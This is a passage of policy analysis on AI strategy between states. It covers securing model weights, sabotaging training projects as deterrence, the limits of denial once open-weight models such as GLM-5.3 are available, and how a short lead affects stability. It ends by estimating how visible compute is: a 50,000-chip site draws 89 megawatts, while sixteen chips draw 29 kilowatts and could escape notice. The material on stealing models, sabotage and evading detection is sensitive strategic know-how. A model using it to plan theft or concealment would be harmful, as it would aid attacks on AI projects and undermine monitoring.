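They argue for keeping model weights secure mainly to stop terrorists from getting them, but their plan for deterrence between states also depends on that security. Sabotage works against a training project because the project sits in a large data centre and takes months. A state that steals the finished weights skips that stage and can spread copies over many small sites, so its rivals have nothing comparable to attack.

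A strategy of denial can protect only secret weights. Guarding Anthropic's servers does not keep anyone from using GLM-5.3, which was free to download by autumn 2026 and could build working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. A government that wanted to deny abilities at that level would have to persuade Beijing to stop Chinese companies from publishing, or accept that denial delays access by only a few months.

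A lead of a few months could itself cause trouble, because the leading state is under pressure to use its advantage before rivals catch up, and the rivals have a reason to steal the model or sabotage the project. But a short lead could also reduce tension, because a state that expects to catch up by waiting has less need to take risks. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much damage the leader could do in that time. A rival would have less reason to wait if the leader could permanently disable its defences.

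Chips remain easier to observe than weights. By the earlier estimates, 50,000 B200s running K3 would draw 89 megawatts, and a rival could find a site of that size by satellite or through power records, but could not tell from outside which model was running there. Sixteen B200s are enough to run K3, and a rival would be unlikely to notice them because they draw 29 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen electric kettles.
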